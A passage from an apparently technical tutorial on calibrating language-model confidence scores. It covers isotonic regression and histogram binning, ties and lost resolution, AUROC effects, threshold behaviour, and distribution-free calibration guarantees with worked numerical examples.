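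A score outside the calibration range normally gets the value of the nearest end block. In scikit-learn, the user has to set this option, because the default is to return "not a number". The earlier warning about histogram binning applies even more here, since the end blocks often have the most extreme values. The twelve-answer map would assign a confidence of 0 to a raw score of 0.30, based on two wrong answers that scored above 0.5.

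### Confidences of exactly 0 and 1

When the scores are distinct, isotonic regression assigns a confidence of exactly 1 to the highest-scoring calibration answer if that answer is right, because no higher-scoring answer can lower its fitted value. Similarly, it assigns 0 to the lowest-scoring answer if that answer is wrong. Adding labels narrows the range of scores affected but doesn't prevent these extremes. If answers near the top are right 90% of the time, nine in ten calibration sets will produce a confidence of 1 for some scores, whether the sets contain a hundred answers or a million.

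The log loss for a wrong answer with confidence $p$ is $-\log(1-p)$. This is 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. At a confidence of 1 it is infinite. The average over a test set then becomes infinite too, however good the other confidences are:

$$\frac{1}{400}\big(\ell_1+\dots+\ell_{399}+\infty\big)=\infty.$$

This problem arises in practice even with a fair number of labels. Suppose again that answers near the top are right 90% of the time. The unbroken run of right answers at the top then averages nine answers, or about 1% of 919 calibration answers. So about 1% of new answers get a confidence of 1, and a tenth of those are wrong. With 400 test answers, the chance of at least one infinite loss from the top block alone is roughly one in four. These errors affect the Brier score much less, because a wrong answer with a confidence of 1 adds only 1 to the sum.

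The usual remedy is to clip the output. Hayes and colleagues limit their isotonic fit to the range from 0.01 to 0.99. A wrong answer in the top block then has a log loss of 4.6, which raises the average over 400 answers by about 0.012, while the loss on each right answer there rises by 0.01. The clipped map is no longer perfectly calibrated on its calibration set, but it is off by at most 0.01.

Clipping keeps the log loss finite but doesn't make the confidence believable, since three right answers out of three don't justify 0.99 much better than 1. The pseudo-counts used for small bins give a more sensible figure. With $m = 2$ and an overall accuracy of 0.58, they lower the top block of the twelve-answer map from 1 to 0.83 and raise the bottom block from 0 to 0.29. However, smoothing can put isotonic blocks out of order when their sizes differ greatly. With the same settings, a block containing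 one right answer and no wrong ones gets 0.72, while a block below it with 95 right out of 100 gets 0.94. Running PAV again on the smoothed values, weighted by block size, restores the order.

### When a higher score doesn't mean a better answer

Isotonic regression assumes that the classifier ranks examples correctly, an assumption that *Getting More Out of Small Data Sets* traces to Zadrozny and Elkan. This requires only that accuracy never falls as the raw score rises, so a score can satisfy it while still placing many wrong answers above right ones.

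AUROC gives a quick partial check of isotonic regression's assumption that accuracy never falls as the score rises. If the assumption holds, the true AUROC is at least 0.5, so a measured value clearly below 0.5 rules the assumption out. A value above 0.5 doesn't prove it, because accuracy may still dip over part of the score range.

Some language model scores fail even this check. Hayes and colleagues scored Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 700 hard questions by their average token log-probability and got an AUROC of 0.413. The model answered 21% of the questions correctly. In a sample like this, the AUROC of an uninformative score would have a standard error of about 0.027, so chance is unlikely to explain a value this far below 0.5. The questions came from seven benchmarks on which the model's accuracy ranged from 2% to 53%, and differences between benchmarks may account for some of the reversal.

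Stated confidences from small models are a milder case. Shen tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on questions about common misconceptions. The AUROC was close to 0.5 for every model under 2 billion parameters. The lowest value, 0.468 for Llama 3.2 3B on 617 misconception questions, is within the range that chance would produce, so these scores look uninformative rather than reversed.

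When the score is uninformative or reversed, isotonic regression merges most or all of the answers into one block and returns roughly the overall accuracy. This happened in Shen's worst cases, where every stated confidence ended up at the same value. This failure is fairly safe because the result is roughly calibrated and people are unlikely to mistake it for a useful signal.

A reversed score still contains information, which isotonic regression can recover by requiring confidence to fall as the score rises. scikit-learn has an "auto" setting that picks the direction from the rank correlation between scores and labels. This is risky for language models because noise determines the direction when the AUROC is near 0.5, and a real reversal on one mix of questions may disappear on another. It is better to treat a reversed score as a reason to look for a different score.

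Local dips in accuracy are harder to spot and do less damage. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the answers where it states 95% confidence and on 80% of those where it states 100%, with equal numbers of each. Isotonic regression gives both groups a confidence of 85%, which is still calibrated because 85% of the merged answers are right. But the map loses resolution, which raises the Brier score for these answers by 0.05² = 0.0025. Prati and Johari describe the monotonicity assumption as what one accepts to avoid choosing bins.

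Whether merging two groups improves the estimates depends on how many labels there are. Merging groups of equal size halves the variance of the estimate but introduces an error of half the true difference in accuracy. It reduces the expected squared error when the true difference is below $\sqrt{2a(1-a)/n}$, where $a$ is the accuracy and $n$ is the number of answers in each group. At an accuracy of 0.8, this threshold is 0.08 for groups of 50 and 0.025 for groups of 500. With 50 answers per stated value, merging therefore gives better estimates even when accuracy really does dip by five points.

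Monotonicity therefore seems a fair assumption for most raw scores with an AUROC well above 0.5. The main exception is a model that states a few confidence values very often, where hundreds of labels per value can show that accuracy really does fall between one value and a higher one. One can then give each of those values its own bin, or use a near-isotonic method that allows some reversals, such as the one in *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* (2022).

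## Why confidence collapses into a few values, and what to do about it

The twelve invented answers have twelve different raw scores, but histogram binning with three bins gives them only two confidences, and isotonic regression gives them only four. Larger calibration sets produce more values, though not many more. Isotonic regression might turn a thousand distinct token probabilities into fifteen confidences. A reader may then find a fifth of all answers marked "83%", with nothing to show which of those to check first.

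### How many values to expect

Histogram binning returns at most one value per bin, and fewer if two bins have the same share of correct answers.

With isotonic regression, the number of blocks depends on how strongly the raw score is related to correctness. If they are unrelated, the expected number of blocks grows only as fast as $\log n$, as Erik Sparre Andersen (1954) in effect showed in *On the fluctuations of sums of random variables II*. For continuous noise, the expected number is exactly $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/n$, which is 7.5 for a thousand observations and 14.4 for a million. Right-or-wrong labels give fewer blocks, because neighbouring blocks with exactly the same share correct count as one.

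A useful score gives more blocks. Meyer and Woodroofe (2000), in *On the Degrees of Freedom in Shape-Restricted Regression*, assumed that each observation is a true value, which never falls along the series, plus Gaussian noise of constant size. They proved that the expected number of distinct fitted values is at most

$$\kappa_0(\Delta+\log n)+\kappa_1\,\Delta^{2/3}\,n^{1/3},$$

where $\Delta$ is the total rise in the true value divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and $\kappa_0$ and $\kappa_1$ are constants. If the true value rises in a straight line, their formulas put the number at about $1.3\,\Delta^{2/3}n^{1/3}$ for large $n$, so eight times as many labels give only twice as many values.

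Suppose a language model's accuracy rises evenly from 40% for its lowest-ranked answers to 95% for its highest. The labels then have a standard deviation of about 0.44 around the true accuracy, so $\Delta$ is 0.55/0.44 = 1.25, and 1,000 labels give about 15 values. This is only a rough guide, because correctness labels aren't Gaussian. Rossellini and colleagues expect the $n^{1/3}$ rate to hold for independent right-or-wrong labels too, but they support this with simulations, not a proof.

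A July 2026 proof gives the exact maximum number of distinct fitted values that $n$ right-or-wrong labels can produce, whatever the data. Every fitted value is a share correct, such as 3/4, and a block with that value needs at least four answers. A block of eight with six right has the same value but uses twice as many labels. The most distinct values therefore come from using fractions in lowest terms, starting with the smallest denominators. The values 0 and 1 need one label each, 1/2 needs two, 1/3 and 2/3 need three each, and 1/4 and 3/4 need four each. The first five values need ten labels and a sixth would bring the total to fourteen, so twelve labels can never give more than five.

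The number of reduced fractions with denominator $b$ is Euler's totient $\varphi(b)$, which is about $6b/\pi^2$ on average. Taking every denominator up to $K$ gives about $3K^2/\pi^2$ values and uses about $2K^3/\pi^2$ labels. Setting the number of labels equal to $n$ and solving for $K$ gives a maximum of about

$$\frac{3}{(4\pi^2)^{1/3}}\,n^{2/3}\approx 0.88\,n^{2/3}.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ this leading term is 88, and the exact count is 89. Dimitriadis and colleagues' earlier bound (2023) was $3n^{2/3}$, or 300.

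Some label sequences reach the maximum. One such sequence has its blocks in increasing order of their averages, with right answers before wrong ones within each block. For ten labels, it is 0, then 1 0 0, then 1 0, then 1 1 0, then 1. PAV averages the labels within each block but doesn't merge the blocks, which gives 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1. Real labels would rarely follow this pattern.

| Calibration labels | Score unrelated to correctness | Accuracy rising from 40% to 95% | Maximum for any labels |
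|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | about 7 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | about 15 | 89 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | about 32 | 409 |

The maximum applies to histogram binning as well, because the proof only needs each output to be the average of the labels that receive it. Adding bins can even backfire. If someone splits 1,000 answers into 200 bins of five, the only possible outputs are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. (Rossellini and colleagues also use the count to derive a guarantee on ECE, which belongs to the next section.)

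### Noise, weak scores and repeated scores

Chance alone produces many of the reversals that PAV merges. Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023), in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, prove that the expected number of distinct values falls as the noise grows. In their illustration, 100 observations with small random errors gave 46 distinct values, and multiplying those errors by ten reduced the number to 13. Their theorem applies to measurements whose noise can be scaled, but the noise in a correctness label can't be reduced, since an answer with an 80% chance of being right still gets either 0 or 1. The only way to reduce this kind of merging is to collect more labels.

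Wüthrich and Ziegel consider the merging a benefit. In their work on insurance pricing, isotonic regression reduced 656 different predictions of motorcycle claim costs to 23 price levels, few enough to inspect one by one. The top level rested on a single claim, so they merged it by hand with the one below. This view has some merit for confidence too. If 1,000 labels produce fifteen values, each value is based on an average of 67 labels, while a thousand separate values would suggest more precision than the data have.

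Confidence also collapses into a few values when the raw score is weak, but then more labels hardly help. If accuracy is nearly the same at every score, going from a thousand labels to a million adds about seven blocks to the isotonic fit, and their values will be almost identical. In this case the collapse is accurate, because the raw score barely distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

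Confidence scores may also take only a few values before anyone fits a map. The stated confidences that Dai and Wang collected did, and token probabilities can bunch up even more tightly. Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, answered 81.0% of GSMHard correctly, and that the ECE of its mean answer-token probability was 0.190. This ECE equals the model's error rate, as it would if practically every score were 1. The largest gap in any single bin was also 0.190, so nearly all the answers were probably in the same bin.

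Isotonic regression lowered that ECE to 0.034, but this is no evidence that the corrected confidences distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the accuracy on the 919 calibration answers, would produce an expected ECE of about 0.02 on the 400 test answers, from sampling error alone.

A step map, like any map whose only input is the raw score, gives the same confidence to two answers that share a score. Temperature and Platt scaling keep distinct scores distinct, but if a model states only eight different values, they also return at most eight.

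Sometimes scores tie only because their probabilities were rounded when stored. Goto (2026), in *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, examined models that recommend products and found that 17% to 19% of the scores in two of them had rounded to exactly 1. In single precision, a probability rounds to 1 once its logit passes about 17.3. After that, the order can be recovered from the logits but not from the stored probabilities. Coarser number formats round to 1 at lower logits. For example, bfloat16, which is common in language models, has no number between 0.996 and 1. It therefore makes sense to save the logits in full precision before computing any probability. The recovered order may not be very useful, though, as Merdjanovska and colleagues found when they broke the ties among stated confidences.

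The number of distinct raw scores in the calibration set and their AUROC help identify the cause. If there are few distinct scores, they were already bunched before calibration. If there are many but their AUROC is close to 0.5, the score barely separates correct answers from incorrect ones. If there are many and the AUROC is good, the calibration map is merging scores mostly because of noise, and the remedies for the map itself are worth trying.

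### What ties do to the ranking

The 35 pairs behind the AUROC of the twelve answers show what the merging costs.

| Confidence | Distinct values | Pairs in the right order | Tied pairs | Pairs in the wrong order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 12 | 28 | 0 | 7 | 0.80 |
| Histogram binning, three bins | 2 | 18 | 15 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Isotonic regression, on its own calibration set | 4 | 27 | 6 | 2 | 0.86 |

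Histogram binning ties 15 pairs, ten of which were in the right order under the raw scores. Each tie counts as half a point, so those ten pairs lose 5 points, the other five gain 2.5, and the total falls from 28 to 25.5. Isotonic regression ties only six pairs, five of which were in the wrong order, so the total rises to 30.

Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil explain this selectiveness geometrically, with the image of a stretched string. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2024) gives a formal proof.

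The isotonic fit can be seen on a graph of the number of right answers so far against the number of answers so far, counting from the lowest score upwards. At the ends of the four isotonic blocks, the graph passes through (2, 0), (6, 2), (9, 4) and (12, 7). A string stretched underneath the graph from (0, 0) touches it at these points and runs straight between them. The slopes of the string's four straight sections, 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, are the fitted confidences.

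The ROC curve is the same graph with different axes. The change of axes keeps straight lines straight, so the string under the first graph becomes a string over the ROC curve, tracing the curve's *convex hull*. The ROC curve of the twelve raw scores has 13 points, and the hull has corners at only five of them: (0, 0), (0, 3/7), (1/5, 5/7), (3/5, 1) and (1, 1). The area under the hull is 30/35.

The hull never dips below the original curve or the diagonal, so on its own calibration set, isotonic regression can't lower AUROC or leave it below 0.5, even for a useless score. For example, if one right and one wrong answer get random scores, their AUROC is 1 or 0 with equal probability, which averages 0.5. After isotonic regression it is 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75, although the scores still carry no information about which answer is right. Larger samples shrink this effect but don't remove it.

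New answers have different chance reversals, which a map fitted to the old answers can't correct. If true accuracy always rises with the raw score, the true ROC curve is already concave, so merging scores lowers the true AUROC.

Grouping scores usually lowers AUROC only slightly. Suppose again that accuracy rises evenly from 40% to 95% along the ranking, so that the raw score has an AUROC of 0.709. Cutting the ranking into $K$ equal groups lowers the AUROC by about $0.21/K^2$, which is 0.023 for three groups, 0.002 for ten and 0.001 for fifteen. Isotonic regression lowers it somewhat more because its blocks vary in size. Even so, a large fall in AUROC after fitting suggests very few bins or a bug in the code, such as mishandled ties.

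### Thresholds that move whole blocks

Ties do more damage when a system has to decide which questions to answer. Suppose it answers when its confidence reaches some threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person. With the raw scores, a threshold can select any number of the twelve answers. With the isotonic map it can select only 0, 3, 6, 10 or 12, and with three-bin histogram binning only 0, 8 or 12. Under the isotonic map, raising the threshold from 0.66 to 0.67 cuts the number of selected answers from six to three, because the middle block has a confidence of 2/3, which is below 0.67 even though a screen would show it as 67%.

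The same thing happens when the threshold stays fixed and the map changes. For example, if a calibration set of 919 answers has a block of 300 with 241 right, the block's confidence is 0.803, and a system with a threshold of 0.80 answers every question in it. If rechecking the labels changes two of those answers from right to wrong, the confidence falls to 0.797, and the system stops answering about a third of all questions. A smooth map would also shift, but only the answers close to the threshold would cross it.

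The missing thresholds matter more for some uses than for others. Berta and colleagues point out that isotonic regression keeps the ROC points that form the convex hull. On the calibration answers, one of those points is always at least as good as any discarded one, however bad accepting a wrong answer is relative to rejecting a right one. Someone who bases the threshold on that comparison therefore loses nothing on those answers.

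Ties matter when a team can check only a fixed number of answers. A team with time to check five of the twelve would start with the least confident, but the lowest block holds two answers and the next holds four. The team can't use the corrected confidences to choose three of those four, because all four have the same value.

Merging near the top of the range can also hide differences that matter to a reviewer. In a block whose true accuracy rises evenly from 90% to 98%, answers at the lower end are wrong five times as often as those at the upper end. Assigning 94% confidence to every answer in the block raises the expected Brier score by 0.08²/12 ≈ 0.0005, which would be hard to see in a comparison of Brier scores.

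### Getting the distinctions back

The easiest remedy is to sort the answers by raw score and report the corrected confidence beside each one. The team with time for five checks can then check the five answers with the lowest raw scores. Histogram binning may occasionally give an answer a lower corrected confidence than one ranked below it, which isotonic regression never does.

Thresholds can go on the raw score too. With a cut-off of 0.74, the model answers eight of the twelve questions and gets six right. Using the raw score also avoids the problem Shen found with isotonic thresholds. Ranking by raw score seems the right default whenever the raw scores are mostly distinct. The reported confidence stays as coarse as before, which matters only if people need to see the difference between two answers in the same block.

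Interpolation makes the confidence itself finer if it varies the values within blocks. scikit-learn interpolates linearly only between blocks, so each block stays flat. Wüthrich and Ziegel prefer a similar rule for prediction, which gives a new score the average of the fitted values on either side. On the twelve answers, this adds three possible values to the existing four, each only for scores in a narrow gap between blocks.

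To remove the flat stretches, one can place each block's confidence at the mean raw score of its answers and join these points with straight lines. For the twelve answers, the points are (0.55, 0), (0.72, 0.5), (0.88, 0.67) and (0.97, 1). This gives 11 distinct confidences and returns the AUROC to 0.80. The Brier score on the calibration set rises from 0.139 to 0.185. But when each answer in turn is left out of the fit, the Brier score is 0.245 with the straight lines, compared with 0.34 for ordinary isotonic regression and 0.234 for the raw scores. Twelve answers are too few to show which method is better, but the improvement over ordinary isotonic regression makes sense, since the lines soften the jumps that single labels cause.

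With lines in place of constant values, the confidences within a block no longer have to match its share of correct answers, so the map loses its exact calibration on the calibration set. It also loses any distribution-free guarantee on ECE, because no such guarantee is possible for a map that gives every score its own value.

A more thorough version fits a smooth curve from the start. A *regression spline* joins polynomial pieces smoothly at chosen points, called knots, and can be constrained never to fall. Meyer (2008), in *Inference using shape-restricted regression splines*, reports that such constrained splines have a smaller squared error than unconstrained ones and that the choice of knots makes little difference to the fit. The paper covers regression in general, so applying the method to confidence scores would also require keeping the curve between 0 and 1. The method assumes that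 accuracy changes gradually with the raw score. This seems reasonable for averaged token probabilities, but less so for stated confidences, where 95 and 100 may reflect different response patterns rather than neighbouring points on a scale.

In the title of the paper by Berta, Bach and Jordan, "regularized" refers to the monotonicity constraint itself, not to another way of softening the steps. Their procedure starts with all the answers in one bin. It keeps splitting where the share of correct answers differs most between the two sides, weighted by the number of answers, but only if the values still rise from bin to bin. On the twelve answers, the first split falls between 0.80 and 0.85 and gives shares of 1/3 and 5/6. Two more splits, after 0.58 and after 0.91, produce the four isotonic blocks. The procedure then stops because any further split would leave the upper part with a share no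 higher than the lower part.

Berta and colleagues compared this with repeatedly halving equal-width bins, without any constraint, on a classifier of forest types. As the unconstrained bins became finer, they overfitted the calibration set and the log loss on test data rose. The monotone version stopped splitting at about the point where its test loss was lowest. They also applied the Laplace correction to the bin averages. These techniques help against overfitting, but they don't give more values than ordinary isotonic regression, and stopping the splits early would give fewer.

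These changes to the map can't help when the raw scores are tied or uninformative, so a different raw score is needed. Ma and colleagues tracked the running average of Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities through its solutions to GSM8K problems. The averages start out similar for right and wrong solutions, because many solutions open with similar phrases, then rise for the right ones and fall for the wrong ones. Averaging over the whole response therefore captures many small differences that are missing from the last few tokens, whose probabilities are close to 1. The model has already computed these probabilities, so averaging them requires no further model runs.

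They also tried a score that takes more compute. They ran the finished answer through the network several times with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much the probabilities of the answer's final tokens varied. These probabilities can vary even when the answer stays the same. The score stabilized after about five passes, but it needed separate tuning for each model and dataset. Comparing its AUROC with that of the whole-response average on the same labelled answers would help show whether it justifies the extra compute and tuning.

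## How many labelled answers are needed, and what is proved

If 75 of the 100 calibration answers in a bin are right, histogram binning reports a confidence of 0.75, but the true share correct among all answers that fall in that bin might be 0.70 or 0.82. For equal-mass bins, there is a proven upper bound on this error that depends on the number of labels. Isotonic regression has a much weaker guarantee, and temperature and Platt scaling provably can't have one of this kind.

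### Two kinds of guarantee

Gupta and Ramdas define two guarantees, each with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\alpha$. Let $c$ be the corrected confidence of a new answer, and let $\text{acc}(c)$ be the true share correct among all answers that get this confidence. A method is *marginally calibrated* if

$$P\big(\lvert \text{acc}(c)-c\rvert\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where the calibration set and the new answer are both random. It is *conditionally calibrated* if

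$$P\big(\lvert \text{acc}(c)-c\rvert\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every value } c \text{ of the map}\big)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where only the calibration set is random. A distribution-free guarantee requires the inequality to hold for every data distribution.

Gupta and Ramdas illustrate the difference between the marginal and conditional conditions with a map that has two outputs. It assigns a confidence of 0.2 to 90% of cases, of which 30% are positive, and 0.8 to the other 10%, of which 60% are positive. The error is 0.1 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, so the ECE is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the map meets the marginal condition at a tolerance of 0.1, because 90% of cases have an error no larger than that. The conditional condition needs a tolerance of 0.2.

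Marginal calibration is enough if confidence only has to be accurate for most answers. Someone who accepts every answer marked "95%" without review needs that particular value to be accurate, which only conditional calibration guarantees. Conditional calibration also limits the ECE, because the ECE is an average of the errors at each confidence value and can't exceed the largest one.

### Deriving the bound for equal-mass bins

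Start with a single bin containing $m$ independent labels. Let $p$ be its true share correct and $\hat p$ the observed share. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives

$$P\big(\lvert\hat p-p\rvert\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.1 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\sqrt{\log(20)/(2m)}$, which is 0.1 for $m = 150$. So 150 labels are enough to estimate one overall accuracy to within 0.1, nine times out of ten.

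With $B$ bins, all the estimates have to be good at once. If each bin has a failure probability of at most $\alpha/B$, the chance that any of them fails is at most $B \times \alpha/B = \alpha$. In Gupta and Ramdas's version, which leaves out the label of the answer at each edge, every bin has at least $\lfloor n/B\rfloor - 1$ labels. (The brackets mean rounding down.) Putting this number and $\alpha/B$ into Hoeffding's inequality gives

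$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2B/\alpha)}{2(\lfloor n/B\rfloor-1)}}.$$

Equal-mass binning is conditionally calibrated with this $\varepsilon$ for any data distribution if the scores are distinct and $n \ge 2B$. Breaking ties at random removes the need for distinct scores.

Adding bins increases $\varepsilon$ mainly because each bin gets fewer labels. Going from one bin to ten leaves each bin with a tenth of the labels, which multiplies $\varepsilon$ by about 3.2. Requiring all ten estimates to be accurate at once raises the logarithm from 3.0 to 5.3, which multiplies $\varepsilon$ by only 1.3.

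### Why the same answers can set the edges and the averages

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent labels, and it isn't obvious that the labels in a bin are independent when the same calibration set determined the bin's edges. Earlier proofs avoided the problem by splitting the calibration set, using one part to set the edges and the other to compute the averages.

Gupta and Ramdas showed that the split is unnecessary. Suppose there are nine calibration answers and the edge is at the fifth-lowest score, say 0.83, so that four answers score below it. Given the edge, we know only that these four scores are below 0.83, so the answers are distributed exactly like four fresh answers drawn from all those that score below 0.83. Their labels are therefore independent, and each is 1 with a probability equal to the true accuracy in that range. The same holds for the four answers above the edge,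 and for any number of edges.

The exception is the answer that defines the edge. Its score is exactly 0.83, so it isn't a random draw from either bin, and the proof leaves out its label. Zadrozny and Elkan's original method keeps that label. One label can change an average of $\lfloor n/B\rfloor$ labels by at most $1/\lfloor n/B\rfloor$, so the guarantee also holds for the original method if $\varepsilon$ is increased by this amount. With 1,000 answers and ten bins, the increase is 0.01.

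The argument depends on setting the bin edges without looking at the labels, so it doesn't apply to isotonic regression, which uses the labels to place them.

Stated confidences with one bin per value are easier to handle because the bins are fixed before data collection. The formula then applies to each bin, with the number of answers in that bin replacing $\lfloor n/B\rfloor - 1$. If a model uses five values, $\varepsilon$ is 0.08 for a value with 400 answers and 0.21 for one with 50.

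### Choosing the number of bins

For $\alpha = 0.1$, the formula gives these values of $\varepsilon$.

| Calibration answers | 2 bins | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

For the twelve invented answers in three bins, $\varepsilon$ is 0.83, which is almost no guarantee. With the 919 answers that Ma and colleagues used for calibration, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.11 for five bins and 0.17 for ten.

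$B$ can be set to the largest number of bins that keeps the error within a chosen tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 requires about 230 answers per bin with five bins and 270 with ten. A tolerance of 0.05 requires about four times as many, or roughly 1,000 per bin. $\alpha$ matters less because it appears only inside the logarithm. With 1,000 answers in five bins, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises $\varepsilon$ from 0.11 to 0.13.

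Gupta and Ramdas suggest five bins for 1,000 answers, ten for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000. They describe how they balance a small error against having more bins as subjective. The formula can't settle that balance, because it measures only calibration and so would always lead to a single bin.

Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, add the missing cost, which is the resolution lost by giving different scores the same confidence. They measure the total by how much the Brier score exceeds that of a perfect correction. Ignoring logarithms, their upper bound on this excess has the form

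$$\frac{B}{n}+\frac{1}{B^2},$$

with a constant in front of each term. The first term comes from noise in the bin averages and the second from lost resolution. The sum is smallest when $B$ grows in proportion to $n^{1/3}$, so eight times as many labels justify twice as many bins. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) had already suggested about $n^{1/3}$ bins, by treating histogram binning as a classifier and borrowing a known result about how fast such classifiers improve.

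We can work out the constants for the earlier example of a model whose accuracy rises evenly from 40% for its lowest-ranked answers to 95% for its highest. The variance of a correctness label averages about 0.19, so noise adds $0.19B/n$ to the Brier score. Accuracy rises by $0.55/B$ within each bin, so lost resolution adds $0.55^2/(12B^2)$. The sum is smallest when $B = (0.26n)^{1/3}$, which rounds to 6 bins for 1,000 labelled answers, 11 for 5,000 and 17 for 20,000. These numbers are close to those Gupta and Ramdas suggest, although their reasoning is different.

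The excess Brier score also changes little near its minimum. With 1,000 answers, it is 0.0019 for six bins, 0.0020 for five and 0.0022 for ten. Since five bins give almost the same score as ten but a smaller $\varepsilon$ (0.11 rather than 0.16), fewer bins seem the better choice at this size. With 200 answers, only a single bin keeps $\varepsilon$ below 0.1, so a guarantee at that level with more than one bin requires more labels.

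Sun and colleagues' result requires more assumptions than the calibration bound. Accuracy must never fall as the score rises, and it can rise only slightly within a small slice of the ranking. If accuracy can jump, their bound on the lost resolution shrinks only as $1/B$.

### How cautious the bound is

Gupta and Ramdas tested the theory on 30,000 records of credit card customers, some of whom defaulted. They trained a classifier on 10,000 records and corrected it with Platt scaling on another 5,000. From the remaining 15,000 they drew a calibration set and a test set of 5,000, fitted ten equal-mass bins, and repeated the draw 100 times.

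| Method with ten bins | Goal, with ε = α = 0.1 | Labels the theory requires | Labels that were enough in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data for edges and averages | marginal calibration | about 1,500 | 500 |
| Calibration set split in two | marginal calibration | 17,500 | 1,000 |

The theoretical figure of 1,500 comes from a slightly smaller bound, with $\log(2/\alpha)$ in place of $\log(2B/\alpha)$, because marginal calibration doesn't require all the bins to be well calibrated at once. The original method requires 2,900 labelled answers for conditional calibration.

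The figure of 17,500 comes from the older bound of Gupta and colleagues, with about 8,000 answers for setting the edges and 9,500 for the averages. It uses 100 for a constant that is at least 2,000 in the proof, because Gupta and Ramdas assumed that a better proof might reduce it. With the proven constant, the edges alone would take about 166,000 answers. Splitting the data between the two steps also made the results worse in practice. With 1,000 labels, 79% of the test cases had a confidence within 0.05 of the observed rate when the same labels were used for both steps, compared with 63% when they were split.

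The formula requires 1,500 labels where 500 were enough because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for a true accuracy of 0.5, where labels vary most, and it isn't exact even there. Suppose 1,000 answers are split evenly among ten bins and the accuracy is about 0.8 in each one. Each bin's average then has a standard deviation of 0.04, and by the normal approximation all ten averages are within 0.10 of the truth 90% of the time. The formula gives 0.16 instead of 0.10. The typical error in a bin is about 0.03. Gupta and Ramdas also prove that the expected ECE is at most $\sqrt{B/(2n)}$, which is 0.07 here.

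A bound that uses the observed variance of the labels can be tighter when accuracy is high. Gupta and colleagues prove one for bins fixed in advance. In a ten-bin map, a bin with 1,000 labels, 95% of them correct, has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.040 under their bound and 0.051 under Hoeffding's inequality. With only 100 labels in the bin, the values are 0.24 and 0.16, so their bound is tighter only for large and very accurate bins.

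The gap between the guaranteed and measured performance nearly disappeared as the calibration set grew. With 7,000 labels, the measured performance appeared slightly worse than the guarantee, because noise in the test labels makes a map look less calibrated than it is and 5,000 test cases were too few to check such a precise bound.

In the same experiment, isotonic regression did well on marginal calibration but badly on conditional calibration. Some of its blocks hold few answers, so their values can be far off without affecting many cases. For a language model, a small block at the top of the range may determine which answers nobody reviews.

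### Why one-to-one maps can't have such a guarantee

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling are one-to-one, so they never give two different raw scores the same corrected confidence. Gupta and colleagues proved that no one-to-one method can have a distribution-free guarantee in which $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero as the number of labels grows.

The proof uses a contrived data distribution. It takes a pool of, say, a billion answers, each with its own raw score, and a coin toss for each answer decides in advance whether it is right or wrong. Calibration answers and new answers both come from this pool at random.

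Only one answer in the pool has any given score, so the true accuracy at that score is exactly 0 or exactly 1. A one-to-one map keeps all the scores apart. To be calibrated, it would have to give a confidence near 1 to each right answer and near 0 to each wrong one. But a thousand labels say nothing about the coin tosses of the other answers in the pool. Whatever confidence the map gives a new answer, it will be at least 0.5 away from the truth about half the time. No tolerance below 0.5 can therefore hold with a probability of 90%. (The limit that Gupta and colleagues state is lower, 0.2 for $\alpha = 0.1$, but it too stays the same however many labels there are.)

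Histogram binning can calibrate this pool. With ten equal-mass bins, each bin covers about 100 million answers, half of them right, so a confidence near 0.5 is correct for every bin. Binning learns no more from the labels than the one-to-one map did from the same labels. It succeeds because calibration only concerns groups of answers with the same confidence, and binning creates groups large enough that their accuracy can be estimated.

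More generally, a method can have such a guarantee only if its possible outputs form a *countable* set, one whose members can be put in a list. Some outputs in a countable set must have a probability above zero, so labels can accumulate at them. If the outputs fill an interval, each may occur only once. Replacing isotonic steps with sloping lines, as in the previous section, therefore loses the guarantee. Computers round outputs to finitely many values, but single precision has about a billion between 0 and 1, so the rounding doesn't help someone with a thousand labels.

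A countable set of outputs is necessary for guaranteeing calibration, but not sufficient. If a model states only eight different confidences, Platt scaling may fit none of them well, because its two parameters can't match eight arbitrary accuracies. Histogram binning with one bin per value could match them all, given enough labelled answers.

The theorem shows that parametric maps fail for some distribution, not that they are inaccurate in practice. In the proof's distribution, accuracy jumps between 0 and 1 from each score to the next. Real accuracy probably changes more smoothly. If it follows the sigmoid curve that Platt scaling assumes, the fitted curve has a mean squared error of about $2v/n$, where $v$ is the average variance of a label and 2 is the number of parameters. For ten bins, noise alone contributes $10v/n$. With $v = 0.19$ and 1,000 labels, the square roots of these errors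 are 0.02 and 0.04, so Platt scaling would be about twice as accurate.

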